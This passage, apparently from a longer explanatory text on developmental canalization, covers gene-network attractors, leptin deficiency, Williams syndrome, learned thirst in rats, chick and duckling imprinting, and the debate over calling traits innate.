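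The basins also explain why the *hunchback* boundary is sharp. Every nucleus starts with some Hunchback protein made from the mother's RNA. On the model's scale, the nucleus at 45% of the egg's length starts with 39.1 units, and any amount above 37.5 leads to a state with *hunchback* on. The nucleus at 47% starts with 32.7 units, and any amount below 34.2 leads to a state with *Krüppel* on and *hunchback* off. A small difference in the starting amount therefore makes a large difference to the outcome only near the edge of a basin.

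### Wagner's model, with two genes

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner proposed a much simpler kind of network in 1994, and Le Rouzic (2022), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, describes how later researchers used it. In the common version, a gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). A table of weights, *W*, gives the effect of each gene on every other gene and on itself, with positive weights for activation and negative ones for repression. Each gene's next state is the sign of its weighted inputs:

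*s*(*t* + 1) = sign(*W* *s*(*t*)).

Suppose there are two genes. Each activates itself with weight 1.5 and represses the other with weight −1, and they start at (+1, −1), with gene 1 on and gene 2 off. The inputs are

gene 1: 1.5 × (+1) + (−1) × (−1) = +2.5

gene 2: (−1) × (+1) + 1.5 × (−1) = −2.5.

The signs match the current state, so the state holds. It still holds if a mutation halves any one weight. Halving a gene's effect on itself leaves an input of size 1.75, halving its effect on the other gene leaves an input of size 2, and the signs stay the same in both cases.

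A larger mutation breaks the pattern. If the weight from gene 2 to gene 1 changes from −1 to +2, gene 1's input becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so gene 1 switches off. Gene 2 stays off, so the system moves to (−1, −1), where the inputs are −3.5 and −0.5, and stays there.

The tipping point for this weight is +1.5. A network with a weight of −1 and another with +1.4 both keep the pattern (+1, −1), so the difference between them is cryptic genetic variation. If a mutation then adds 0.2 to the weight in both, the first network keeps its pattern and the second loses it.

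A network that resists mutation may still fail to recover from some disturbances to its state. If the starting levels can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, a start of (0.6, 0.2) gives inputs of +0.7 and −0.3, and the system goes to (+1, −1). If something then switches gene 2 fully on, the system moves to (+1, +1), where both inputs are +0.5, and stays there. This small network has four attractors, one for each combination of on and off.

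### Robustness that nobody selected for

In 2002, Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman used networks of Wagner's type to test whether insensitivity to mutation has to be selected for directly. They simulated populations of sexually reproducing networks whose weights mutated. Each network started from a given pattern of gene activity and could leave offspring only if its genes settled into a steady pattern within a limited number of steps. They varied how strongly selection favoured a particular target pattern. Some runs had no target, so any steady pattern was acceptable.

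They then mutated the evolved networks and measured how much the final pattern changed. The networks had become less sensitive to mutation even without a target, and more densely connected networks were less sensitive than sparse ones. Le Rouzic describes the reduced sensitivity as an indirect response to selection on stability alone.

A likely reason is that mutation and the mixing of parents' genes keep altering the weights. A network that only just settles will often have offspring that fail to settle and so leave no descendants. More offspring survive when a network settles by a wide margin, as the two-gene network does with inputs of 2.5, because they can still settle with slightly altered weights. Over many generations, networks with wide margins become more common in the population.

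Direct selection for resistance to mutation is probably weak. Few individuals in any generation carry a new mutation that buffering would make harmless, so a gene that improves buffering brings little advantage. In the simulations, however, a population can become robust to mutation even when selection requires only that development reach some steady state. That requirement is still a form of selection, and without it the networks would have had no pressure to settle.

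The kind of stability that selection favours also matters. Le Rouzic reports a 2018 study in which selection required networks to stay in a steady state but not to reach it from a different state. These networks became resistant to mutation but sensitive to their environment. In Le Rouzic's own simulations, five measures of robustness (covering early and late mutations, early and late noise, and the steadiness of gene activity) were substantially correlated, but direct selection could still change them separately. A trait's resistance to mutation is therefore some evidence that it will resist environmental changes, but its response to those changes still needs to be tested.

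Robustness can also evolve through direct selection. Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023), in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, simulated organisms with several cell types. In some runs, a gene controlled how sensitive those cell types were to mutation. Selection favoured high robustness while the environment stayed constant and lower robustness after it changed, when new traits became useful. The 2002 simulations show that robustness can evolve without direct selection, but they do not rule out direct selection in any particular case.

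### Canalizing logic

Another source of stability lies in how a single gene responds to its inputs. A rule is canalizing if one input, at one particular value, fixes the output whatever the other inputs do. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, gives the example

*x*<sub>1</sub> OR (*x*<sub>2</sub> AND *x*<sub>3</sub>).

If *x*<sub>1</sub> is on, the gene is on, whatever *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are both off, the gene is off. Kadelka calls a rule nested canalizing when its inputs can be ordered so that each one can determine the output if the earlier ones have not. In this example, flipping one randomly chosen input changes the output 5 times in 12 on average. A rule at the other extreme turns a gene on only when an odd number of its inputs are on. Its output can't be determined until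 every input is known, and every flip changes it.

Canalizing rules would be rare if genes acquired their rules at random. Three on–off inputs have 8 combinations, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules, of which 118 (46%) are canalizing. With four inputs the share is about 5%, and with five it is 0.03%. Yet Kadelka finds that experts' on–off models of real gene networks consist almost entirely of canalizing rules, often nested ones. Networks with such rules have fewer attractors than networks with random rules, and two starting states that differ in one gene are more likely to reach the same attractor.

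Kadelka offers three possible explanations for why these rules are so common, all of which can be partly true. Selection may favour organisms that develop normally despite disturbances. It may favour networks that store hidden variation and release it under stress, although the objections already raised against Hsp90 as an evolved aid to adaptation apply here too. Or the chemistry may simply tend to produce canalizing rules, for instance when several proteins must bind to DNA together before a gene responds. In that case, gene networks would have been fairly stable from the start.

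The figures probably overstate how common canalizing logic is in nature. Almost all the models describe a few well-studied species, and researchers may be more likely to publish a network with interesting properties. Some modellers also assume nested canalizing rules when their data fit several possible rules, so later surveys of their models include these assumed rules in the count.

### Yeast genes whose loss increases variation

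If buffering is spread across a network, many different genes should contribute to it. *Channelling Evolution* (Niven, 2004) describes how Bergman and Siegal tested this in simulated networks of ten genes. Populations founded by networks with one gene deleted varied much more than populations founded by intact ones. The simulations contained nothing like Hsp90, so losing a gene could expose hidden variation even if that gene had no special protective function.

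In *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2008), Levy and Siegal looked for the same effect in baker's yeast. They used microscope data on 4,718 strains, each missing a different gene, with about 200 cells per strain and 220 measurements of features such as cell size and the angle of the bud. The cells of one strain are nearly identical genetically and grew in the same conditions, so they differ mostly because of chance and tiny differences in their surroundings. For each strain, Levy and Siegal measured how much more its cells varied than expected, given that a feature's spread often depends on its average.

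They identified 502 genes whose loss seemed to increase variation, and estimated that about 333 of these, or 7% of the genes tested, were genuine. They then repeated the measurements on 50 of the strongest candidates and 50 comparison strains, taking care to limit the build-up of new mutations. The candidates again varied more, but cells without the gene *RAD27* no longer stood out. Losing this gene raises the mutation rate, so the original strain probably varied more because it had accumulated mutations over many generations.

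The genes on the list do many different jobs, including maintaining chromosomes, controlling cell division and responding to stress. Their proteins tend to interact with more partners than those of other genes that yeast can live without, which fits the idea that buffering depends on the network. As with Hsp90, though, a gene whose loss destabilises development did not necessarily evolve as a buffer. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* gives the same caution. The yeast data also concern chance variation between similar cells, so they do not show whether the same genes hide genetic differences.

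### Attractors also hold abnormal patterns

An attractor can hold an abnormal outcome as firmly as a normal one, like the side valley on Waddington's hillside. In the two-gene network, the mutation that changed a weight from −1 to +2 moved the system from (+1, −1) to (−1, −1). If the weight then returns to −1, the inputs at (−1, −1) are −0.5 for both genes, so both stay off even though the mutation has been reversed.

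Hunchback protein activates its own gene, *hunchback*. In the model of Vennettilli and colleagues, strong enough feedback gives a nucleus two stable levels of the protein, one high and one low. When simulated embryos began with too little Hunchback, some nuclei near the head stayed at the low level even though plentiful Bicoid made the high level more stable. Feedback also sharpens the boundary between high and low levels of Hunchback, but random fluctuations can flip a nucleus near the boundary from one level to the other, so the boundary's position varies more between embryos. The best compromise in the model was weak feedback, only slightly stronger than the minimum that produces two stable levels.

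Real embryos also settle on the wrong pattern when the disturbance is large. If the mother supplies no Bicoid, the embryo lacks a head and thorax and grows tail structures at the front. But *A gene expression atlas of a bicoid-depleted Drosophila embryo reveals early canalization* found that every combination of active gap genes in embryos with very little Bicoid also occurs somewhere in a normal embryo. By this measure, individual cells still reach normal states, even though the embryo cannot survive.

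An abnormal attractor can have a larger basin than the normal one. Marques-Pita and Rocha (2013), in *Canalization and control in automata networks*, studied an on–off model of the genes that fix the front and back of each body segment in the fly. The model has 15 genes and proteins in each of four cells, about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible states and ten attractors. Its original developers estimated that about 90% of the states lead to a mutant pattern with abnormally broad stripes, and only about 1 in 120,000 to the normal pattern. Marques-Pita and Rocha found that the normal basin is larger than this estimate, but a network started at random would still usually fail to reach the normal pattern. A normal embryo reaches it because genes that act earlier, including the gap genes, have already put the network in the right basin.

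## Hunger, thirst and sociability when a gene or an early experience is missing

A newborn animal has to find some things pleasant and others unpleasant before it knows what any of them are. The genome has to produce these reactions without encoding every food, danger or companion the animal might meet.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026). The steering subsystem, which makes up less than 10% of the brain's volume, consists of the mainly genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that supply drives and rewards. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. In Byrnes's account, its output is useless at first, and it acquires its content within a lifetime.

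The steering subsystem directs learning largely through a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes or thoughts as good or bad. In an example he calls oversimplified, Byrnes suggests that the cortex learns in roughly similar ways in squirrels and humans, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status.

The division also explains why the brain processes some sights twice. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a diving bird. Genes can't wire the escape response to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent birds, because those neurons get their role from experience and could differ from mouse to mouse. A separate visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, can detect the shape from birth. Such a circuit can only respond to simple cues, so most of what an adult wants must be linked to drives through learning.

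### What the cell atlases found

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that the two subsystems also differ in the cells they are made of. They start from recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which group millions of cells into types according to which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum have the greatest variety of cell types. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in somewhat different proportions, while most of the small clusters of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

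Chen and Macosko interpret these data to mean that the learning subsystem grows by repeating a few standard modules, much as one wiring rule can cover a grid of any size, so a larger cortex needs little extra genetic information. The steering subsystem needs a separate circuit for each of many unrelated problems. Even swallowing requires dozens of head muscles to contract in order while the animal is not breathing in. On this view, much of what the genome specifies about behaviour is in the steering subsystem, including the drives behind compassion, social bonding and curiosity.

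Other experiments give this some support. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation, and electrical stimulation of the human midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair and shame. But the atlases can't show what the cell types are for, and many may control reflexes such as swallowing rather than motives. The match is also imperfect, because the thalamus has many cell types but isn't on Chen and Macosko's list of steering regions. Their paper doesn't independently confirm Byrnes's theory either, since they credit him with inspiring it. Adam Marblestone, who favours the theory, writes in Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details".

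### How fat stores control hunger

Hunger is the drive whose mechanism researchers understand best. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* (2025) describes the main pathway. Fat cells release the hormone leptin into the blood, roughly in proportion to the amount of body fat. In the hypothalamus, leptin activates POMC neurons, which reduce appetite, and inhibits AgRP neurons, which increase it. When someone fasts or loses fat, leptin falls, the balance between the two groups of neurons reverses, and the person gets hungrier.

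Hunger then has to lead the animal to food. According to Bradford Lowell, a neuroscientist quoted in Neuroscience News' *How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice*, activity in the AgRP neurons feels unpleasant. Sights and smells that signal food reduce this activity, and the relief acts as a reward, so the mouse learns to approach those signals and to repeat whatever led to them. The genome therefore only has to supply the unpleasant feeling and a way of ending it, because the animal can learn what food looks like and where to find it.

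Leptin is a proxy cue, a simple signal that stands in for something evolution favoured tracking, in this case the body's energy reserves. Proxy cues fail when they stop matching what they stand for. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou keep to the old schedule and no longer arrive when the plants are at their best.

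### Children who make no working leptin

In congenital leptin deficiency, the leptin signal fails because of mutations in a single gene. *Monogenic forms of childhood obesity due to mutations in the leptin gene* (Funcke, von Schnurbein and colleagues, 2014) describes the condition as rare and recessive and lists the eight mutations known to cause it at the time.

These children's hypothalamus receives no signal of how much fat they carry. They become intensely hungry and gain weight rapidly from the first year of life, and fat eventually makes up 55–60% of their body weight, according to *Hypothalamic obesity* (2026). Researchers have not found a measurable difference in how much energy the children use, so overeating probably explains most of the gain. Many also do not go through puberty, and their immune systems work poorly. Byrnes describes reduced fertility as part of the normal response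 to undernourishment, so these children's bodies seem to be responding as if they were starving.

Replacing leptin greatly reduces appetite and body fat in people who lack it. In 1999, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues reported on the first child treated, a nine-year-old girl who weighed about 94 kilograms. She lost 16.4 kilograms of fat in 12 months of injections, according to *When Leptin Is Not There*, which also describes a second child who lost 10.7 kilograms over 36 months. When Farooqi's team followed three treated children in 2002, leptin cut the amount they ate at a test meal by up to 84%. Treated adults report less hunger and feel fuller before and after meals, according to *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity*. *Management of Childhood Obesity* (2026) notes that weight-loss programmes and psychotherapy had not worked for patients with the condition, but that leptin greatly reduced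 their preoccupation with food.

A nine-year-old girl and her six-year-old brother were severely obese despite having leptin in their blood, because a mutation had made the hormone inactive. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin* reports that injections of working leptin quickly improved their eating. When the mutation is in the leptin receptor instead, even very high doses have no effect, according to *Leptin Receptor b (LEPRb) Mutations Disrupt Hypothalamic Control of the Reproductive Axis* (2026). So in the children who lacked working leptin, the rest of the pathway was intact and could respond to the hormone. Most people with obesity already have high leptin levels, and *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* (2026) explains that extra leptin is not a general treatment for them.

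The leptin pathway tolerates the loss of one of the two copies of the gene, and it corrects for ordinary changes in diet and activity. But it has no second route for information about fat stores, so nothing compensates for the complete loss of leptin in the way that *Krüppel* and *knirps* apparently compensate for each other in fly embryos.

Prader-Willi syndrome results from the loss of several genes on chromosome 15 that are normally active only on the copy from the father, and it affects roughly 1 in 15,000 to 20,000 births. Babies with the syndrome have weak muscles and feed so poorly that many need a feeding tube. Within a few years most of them become hungry almost all the time, and families often have to lock up food. Their fat cells make leptin, and no single hormone reverses the syndrome the way leptin reverses the hunger of children who lack it.

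### Williams syndrome and friendliness to strangers

Genetic changes can also shift how much people want company. Williams syndrome, which occurs in about 1 in 7,500 births, results from a deletion on one copy of chromosome 7, so people with the syndrome have one copy of each deleted gene instead of two. The usual deletion removes 1.55 million bases and 26 genes, while about 5% of cases lose 1.84 million bases and 28 genes, according to *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*. The usual deletion is about 0.05% of the genome, or some 0.4 megabytes of information.

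People with Williams syndrome often have heart problems and mild to moderate intellectual disability, but one of their most distinctive features is their friendliness. From infancy they show an unusual interest in people, look at faces and eyes more than others do, and approach strangers readily. In studies reviewed by *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*, they rated unfamiliar faces as more approachable than others their age did, and were more likely to choose to approach faces that looked untrustworthy. These tendencies can put them in danger in everyday life.

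These results alone don't show a stronger social drive. The comparison groups were the same age as the people with Williams syndrome but differed in intellectual ability, so some of the difference could reflect poorer judgement about whom to trust. Other findings suggest that motivation changes as well. In *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, mice lacking a copy of a single gene from the region were unusually sociable. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* reports that people with the syndrome learn better from social feedback, as one would expect if they find social contact especially rewarding.

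The tendency to approach people can become stronger without the abilities that normally accompany it. Children with Williams syndrome have trouble keeping friends, and *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (2026) suggests that the reasons include standing too close to others, difficulty with interactive play and few shared interests. Many also have anxiety, though less about social situations than about other things.

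People with an extra copy of the same region, rather than a missing one, tend towards the opposite profile. *The sociability spectrum* reports that over 90% of them are diagnosed with autism. That figure may be too high for carriers in general, because doctors are more likely to order genetic tests for children who already have difficulties. *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation* links the duplication to delayed speech and severe separation anxiety. If losing a copy and gaining one change behaviour in opposite directions, the amount of some gene product in the region probably matters. *Gtf2i* is the obvious candidate, but mice with an extra copy of it were not less sociable, so it can't be the whole explanation.

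People with the same deletion still differ in how sociable they are. *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases rules out coding variation* examined whether variants in the protein-coding parts of their other genes explain these differences, and found that they did not account for much. The remaining possible explanations are DNA outside those parts, experience and chance.

### Learning that water ends thirst

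Rats' response to thirst is only partly built in. They can lick, lap and swallow from birth, and within days dehydration makes them swallow more of any water that an experimenter puts in their mouths. But newly weaned rats that become dehydrated for the first time don't look for water.

In *The Acquisition of an Appetite* (2000), Hall, Arnold and Myers showed that young rats have to learn to seek water when they are dehydrated. Rats that the researchers had protected from dehydration started doing this later than others, but a single experience of water while dehydrated could be enough to establish the response. Changizi, McGehee and Hall extended the work in 2002 and concluded that rats learn to seek food when they are short of it, as well as water when they are dehydrated.

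This need for experience would probably never show in an ordinary rat. Once it starts eating dry food it becomes thirsty, and there is usually water nearby, so it soon gets the experience it needs. The rat inherits the discomfort, the swallowing reflexes and an ability to learn quickly which action brings relief, but thirst develops reliably partly because water is usually there when the rat first needs it.

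Thirst also becomes more specific with age. *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats* reports that six-day-old pups took in less after being given either milk or salt water. At 15 days, only milk had this effect, which suggests that very young pups respond mainly to dehydration and that hunger for nutrients develops later. *Thirst-induced anorexias and the ontogeny of thirst in the rat* reports that thirst triggered through a hormone system in the brain became specific to water only after 16 days of age.

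Even the feeling of having drunk enough depends on learning. Drinking relieves thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* using sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body gains no water. Activity in the neurons that drive thirst still fell in proportion to the amount drunk, and it stayed low for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone did not have this effect, so the signal came from water passing through the mouth. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, as a learned response does when the expected result no longer follows. The rapid relief evidently reflects a prediction, based on past drinking, that water will soon reach the blood.

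### Chicks, mealworms and gravity

Chicks also have to connect hunger with the behaviour that satisfies it. A chick starts pecking within hours of hatching, but how well fed it is doesn't affect its pecking until it is about three days old. Hogan (1994), in *Structure and development of behavior systems*, reports experiments showing that age alone does not produce this change. The chick must first learn that pecking leads to eating, by pecking at things and swallowing them. Drinking also starts indirectly, through pecking. Hunt and Smith (1967), in *Pecking and Initial Drinking Responses in Young Domestic Fowl*, found that inexperienced chicks did not drink when they first saw a pool of water, but did peck at small, shiny spots that stood out from their background. Water drops are shiny, so a chick that pecks at one gets a drink.

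The necessary experience may have no obvious connection with the behaviour. In 1979 Josh Wallman reported that chicks prevented from seeing their own feet after hatching later responded to mealworms differently from chicks that had seen their feet. A chick's toes are small, thin and often moving, so looking at them may prepare it to treat a mealworm as something to peck. Nearly every chick has this experience.

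In *Development evolving*, Blumberg (2016) describes a case where gravity was missing during development. Rat pups dropped upside down into warm water normally turn over at once, even as newborns. Researchers flew pregnant rats on the Space Shuttle while their pups' balance organs were developing, and brought them back two days before birth. The pups often sank on their backs without trying to turn over, but a week on Earth corrected this. Blumberg concludes that animals inherit reliable surroundings along with their genes, and he objects to calling any behaviour "hardwired".

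Not all behaviour depends equally on practice, however. Hogan also studied dustbathing, in which a fowl works dust through its feathers to remove excess oil. Chicks raised on wire mesh without dust still developed nearly normal movements in nearly the normal order. By eight days old, chicks also bathed more the longer they had gone without dust, and they needed no particular experience for this. They did have to learn where to bathe, and some birds raised with a skin of feathers on the floor came to prefer bathing on that.

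### Heritable differences in concern for others

People without a rare syndrome also differ genetically in how sociable they are. *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation* found that common variants of *GTF2I*, the human version of the mouse gene, are associated with differences in social behaviour among healthy people. Researchers have studied such differences most closely in callous-unemotional traits, which are a lack of guilt and little empathy or concern for other people's feelings.

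The main evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar conditions, genes are probably the reason. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues analysed teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. They estimated that genes account for 67% of the difference between children with extreme callous-unemotional traits and other children.

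It might seem that a drive can't be typical of a species if people differ in it for genetic reasons. But heritability describes the differences between people and not the trait that they share. It is the ratio

*h*<sup>2</sup> = *V*<sub>G</sub>/*V*<sub>P</sub>,

where *V*<sub>P</sub> is the total variance in a trait and *V*<sub>G</sub> is the part due to genetic differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers could measure people's concern for others, and that scores had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The total variance would be 100. If 67 of that came from genetic differences, heritability would be 67%, yet only about 1 person in 740 would score below 70. Nearly everyone would have plenty of concern for others, and some would have more than the rest. If everyone's score then fell by 20 points, the heritability would still be 67%.

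A trait can also depend entirely on genes yet have almost no heritability. Genes build human eyes, but most people with only one eye lost the other through injury or disease, so genetic differences explain little of the variation in how many eyes people have.

Upbringing can also affect a highly heritable trait. Luke Hyde and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous and unemotional, but this link was weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. In terms of reaction norms, children with different genotypes differed less in one environment than in another.

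Psychopathy is a more severe condition in adults that combines callousness with traits such as deceitfulness and impulsiveness. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of the general population and put its prevalence at 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% among studies that used the most rigorous test, a checklist that clinicians complete from an interview and records. The estimates differ partly because psychopathic traits vary by degree and tests use different cutoffs. Byrnes says he has known a couple of "high-functioning sociopaths" well, and takes them as evidence that people can understand the world without the usual social drives, a point that bears on arguments about AI.

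The threshold model from Waddington's flies shows how such a minority can exist alongside a drive that nearly everyone has. If psychopathic tendencies followed a bell curve, a prevalence of 1.2% would put the threshold for psychopathy 2.26 standard deviations above the mean. A harsher environment that raised everyone's tendency by half a standard deviation would more than triple the share of people above the threshold, to about 4%, leaving 96% below it.

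## Ducklings, chicks and lambs: drives whose object must be learned

A social drive needs an object, but a genome can't contain a description of one particular mother, so many young birds learn what she looks like soon after hatching. In filial imprinting, a chick, duckling or gosling comes to follow something it sees during a sensitive period in its first days. This is normally its mother, but in a laboratory it can be a ball, a rotating box or a person.

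The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in 1935. He noted that it does not occur in every species, since greylag goslings would follow a human keeper but curlew chicks would not. He also claimed that imprinting happens only in a brief critical period and that it is permanent. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews later experiments that contradict the strict form of both claims.

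### How a chick learns what to follow

Experimenters usually hatch chicks in the dark, show them a conspicuous object when they are about a day old, and later let them choose between that object and a new one. The preference score is the percentage of a chick's approach activity directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object.

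A newly hatched chick approaches almost anything conspicuous, especially if it moves. Once the chick knows an object, it snuggles up to it, calls shrilly when it disappears, and avoids unfamiliar things. It does this without food or warmth as a reward. According to McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026), 15 minutes with a very attractive object can produce a preference that lasts at least two days, and longer exposure makes the preference harder to dislodge.

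A young chick also seeks out some of the experience it needs. In 1974 Jackson and Bateson showed day-old chicks a red or yellow flashing light, then gave them a pedal that changed the light's colour. After 15 minutes with the first light, chicks pressed the pedal more often than expected by chance, but after an hour they did not. An early taste for novelty could help a chick learn to recognise its mother from several angles before it settles on her.

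Sleep also matters for imprinting. In an experiment McCabe describes, chicks spent two hours with a rotating red box. Researchers kept one group from sleeping soundly between 5 and 11 hours after this training began. They let the other group rest during those hours, then disturbed it for the next six. The chicks that rested first had an average preference score of 85, while those disturbed earlier averaged 56 and showed no clear sign of having imprinted.

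The sensitive period seems to end largely because the chick has learned what is familiar. Chicks get to know whatever is around them, even the walls of a cage, and then avoid anything else. *Imprinting and Attachment* explains that the period closes when the bird can tell familiar things from new ones, though it may go on learning about the familiar ones. Ducklings raised in diffuse light, with no patterns to learn, stay responsive for longer. Physiology also sets a limit. Thyroid hormones help to time the period, but extra doses can't extend it beyond about ten days after hatching.

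Even after the sensitive period has closed, a chick's preference can change if it is confined with a new object. In 1967 Salzen and Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. The researchers then replaced it with the other ball, and three days later the chicks preferred that one. In some later experiments the first preference partly returned, so those chicks had not forgotten the original object.

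### A crude preference and a separate learner

Chicks can become attached to a ball, so something must lead them to attach to hens in ordinary life. Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and Johan Bolhuis proposed that two systems do this together. A crude built-in preference directs the chick's attention towards things resembling a hen, and a second system learns the features of the particular object in front of it.

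In an experiment published in 1985, day-old chicks saw a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed jungle fowl (the domestic chicken's wild ancestor) or white light alone. Either 2 or 24 hours later, they were given a choice between the box and the fowl. Chicks that had seen the box liked it more than the light-only chicks did, and chicks that had seen the fowl liked the fowl more. These differences were about the same size at both tests, but by the later test all three groups had shifted towards the fowl, even the chicks that had seen only the box. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, confirmed this shift in chicks trained on the box.

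The preference for the fowl can develop without visual experience. In a companion experiment, chicks stayed in the dark until the test, but some spent two one-hour periods in a running wheel when they were about a day old. These chicks preferred the fowl a day later, but not two hours later. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator developed no such preference. Running had this effect only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Running in the dark gives a chick no information about what a hen looks like, so it seems to trigger the preference without determining its object.

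Chicks' unlearned preference is very coarse. In 1988 Johnson and Horn tested chicks with an intact stuffed fowl and a series of damaged ones. The chicks preferred the intact bird only when the alternative was so damaged that no fowl features were recognisable, as when the researchers cut the skin into small pieces and stuck them on a box. They did not prefer a whole fowl to a head and neck alone, a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. McCabe suggests there may be a limit to how much detail a developmental programme can specify without visual input.

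A head and neck is therefore a proxy cue for a mother. It works in a nest because the first large animal a chick sees is almost always the hen that hatched it, and the chick can then learn the details that distinguish her from other hens.

The two systems also respond differently to interference. Removing the IMM, a small region of the forebrain, before training prevents imprinting. A nerve toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the preference for the fowl intact. Testosterone strengthens the preferences of chicks trained on a fowl but not of those trained on a box. In 1989, Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn found that chicks that had already developed the built-in preference could still learn about a red box.

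Together, the two systems make some attachments more stable than others. Bolhuis and Trooster (1988) showed chicks a box on one day and a stuffed fowl on the next, or the reverse. Chicks that saw the box first shifted their preference towards the fowl, while those that saw the fowl first hardly changed. Yet in another experiment, chicks that had spent three days with one live hen came to prefer a second hen after three days with her. A chick's attachment to a hen is thus buffered against a switch to a box, but much less against a switch to another hen.

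### Ducklings that could not hear themselves

Ducklings also use sound to find their mother, and their preference for her call depends on a very specific experience, even though it appears built in. A mallard mother calls her young at about four notes per second. Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator choose this call over those of a wood duck or a chicken, despite never having heard a mallard mother. The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb spent decades studying how they recognize it.

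Duck embryos make sounds inside the egg, so a duckling from a shared incubator has heard its siblings and itself before it hatches. Gottlieb first incubated eggs alone. In the last day before hatching, embryos from shared incubators clapped their bills more at the mallard call, but not at other species' calls. Isolated embryos did not yet make this distinction, though they preferred the mallard call a day after hatching. They had still been able to hear their own sounds.

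He then silenced embryos as well as isolating them. The preference still began to develop, but it was less specific and did not last unless the embryo heard recordings of the ducklings' own contact call. Only calls at four notes per second worked, and the embryo had to hear them within a certain period before hatching.

Gottlieb (1991), in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, also tested whether hearing the contact call protects ducklings from learning to prefer another species' maternal call. Ducklings that had not heard the contact call could acquire such a preference, and they chose the other species' call even when the mallard call was playing too. Ducklings that had heard the contact call did not acquire this preference from the same exposure. Gottlieb writes that he had not believed such a reversal was possible. In his earlier work with ducklings that could hear themselves,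 even prolonged exposure to a wood duck's call had only left them with no preference.

Gottlieb called this experiential canalization. He meant that an animal's ordinary experience, such as a duckling hearing its own voice, can help produce the behaviour typical of its species and make the animal less responsive to unusual influences. He criticized Waddington for crediting genes alone with buffering development and treating experience only as a source of disturbance.

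The genome still has a large role, because it gives the duckling a call at the right rate and ears that respond to the sound. The embryo's own voice is also an unusually dependable part of its expected environment, because it is present wherever the egg is.

### Whether canalized means innate

Before Gottlieb's experiments, the mallard preference would have seemed clearly innate. Lorenz thought that raising an animal in isolation could identify innate traits, since the animal must have inherited any behaviour it had no chance to learn. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that isolation removes only some experiences. If a behaviour still develops normally, it does not need those experiences, but it may need others. Lehrman also thought that the word "innate" discouraged research, because it seems to explain how a behaviour develops without doing so. Gottlieb's isolated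 eggs illustrate the first objection, since each embryo could still hear its own calls.

The philosopher André Ariew (1999) defends the word "innate". He returns to the dispute between Lorenz and Lehrman and identifies innateness with environmental canalization. On this account innateness comes in degrees, and experimenters can test for it while accepting that all development depends on an environment.

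Ariew had earlier rejected two simpler definitions. High heritability is inadequate because it describes only differences between individuals. A flat reaction norm is also inadequate. It might be flat only because animals learn the same thing in every environment tested, as a rat learns in almost any home that water ends thirst.

Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery replied in 2008 that researchers should drop the word "innate". Khalidi (2009) reports in *Should we eliminate the innate?* that they consider innateness a folk notion that gets in the way of inquiry. The everyday idea conflates being hard to change, being typical of the species and being part of what an animal is meant to be like. A trait can have any one of these properties without the others, but someone who hears that it is innate tends to assume all three. Canalization covers only the first, so on their view a scientist who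 means "canalized" should say so.

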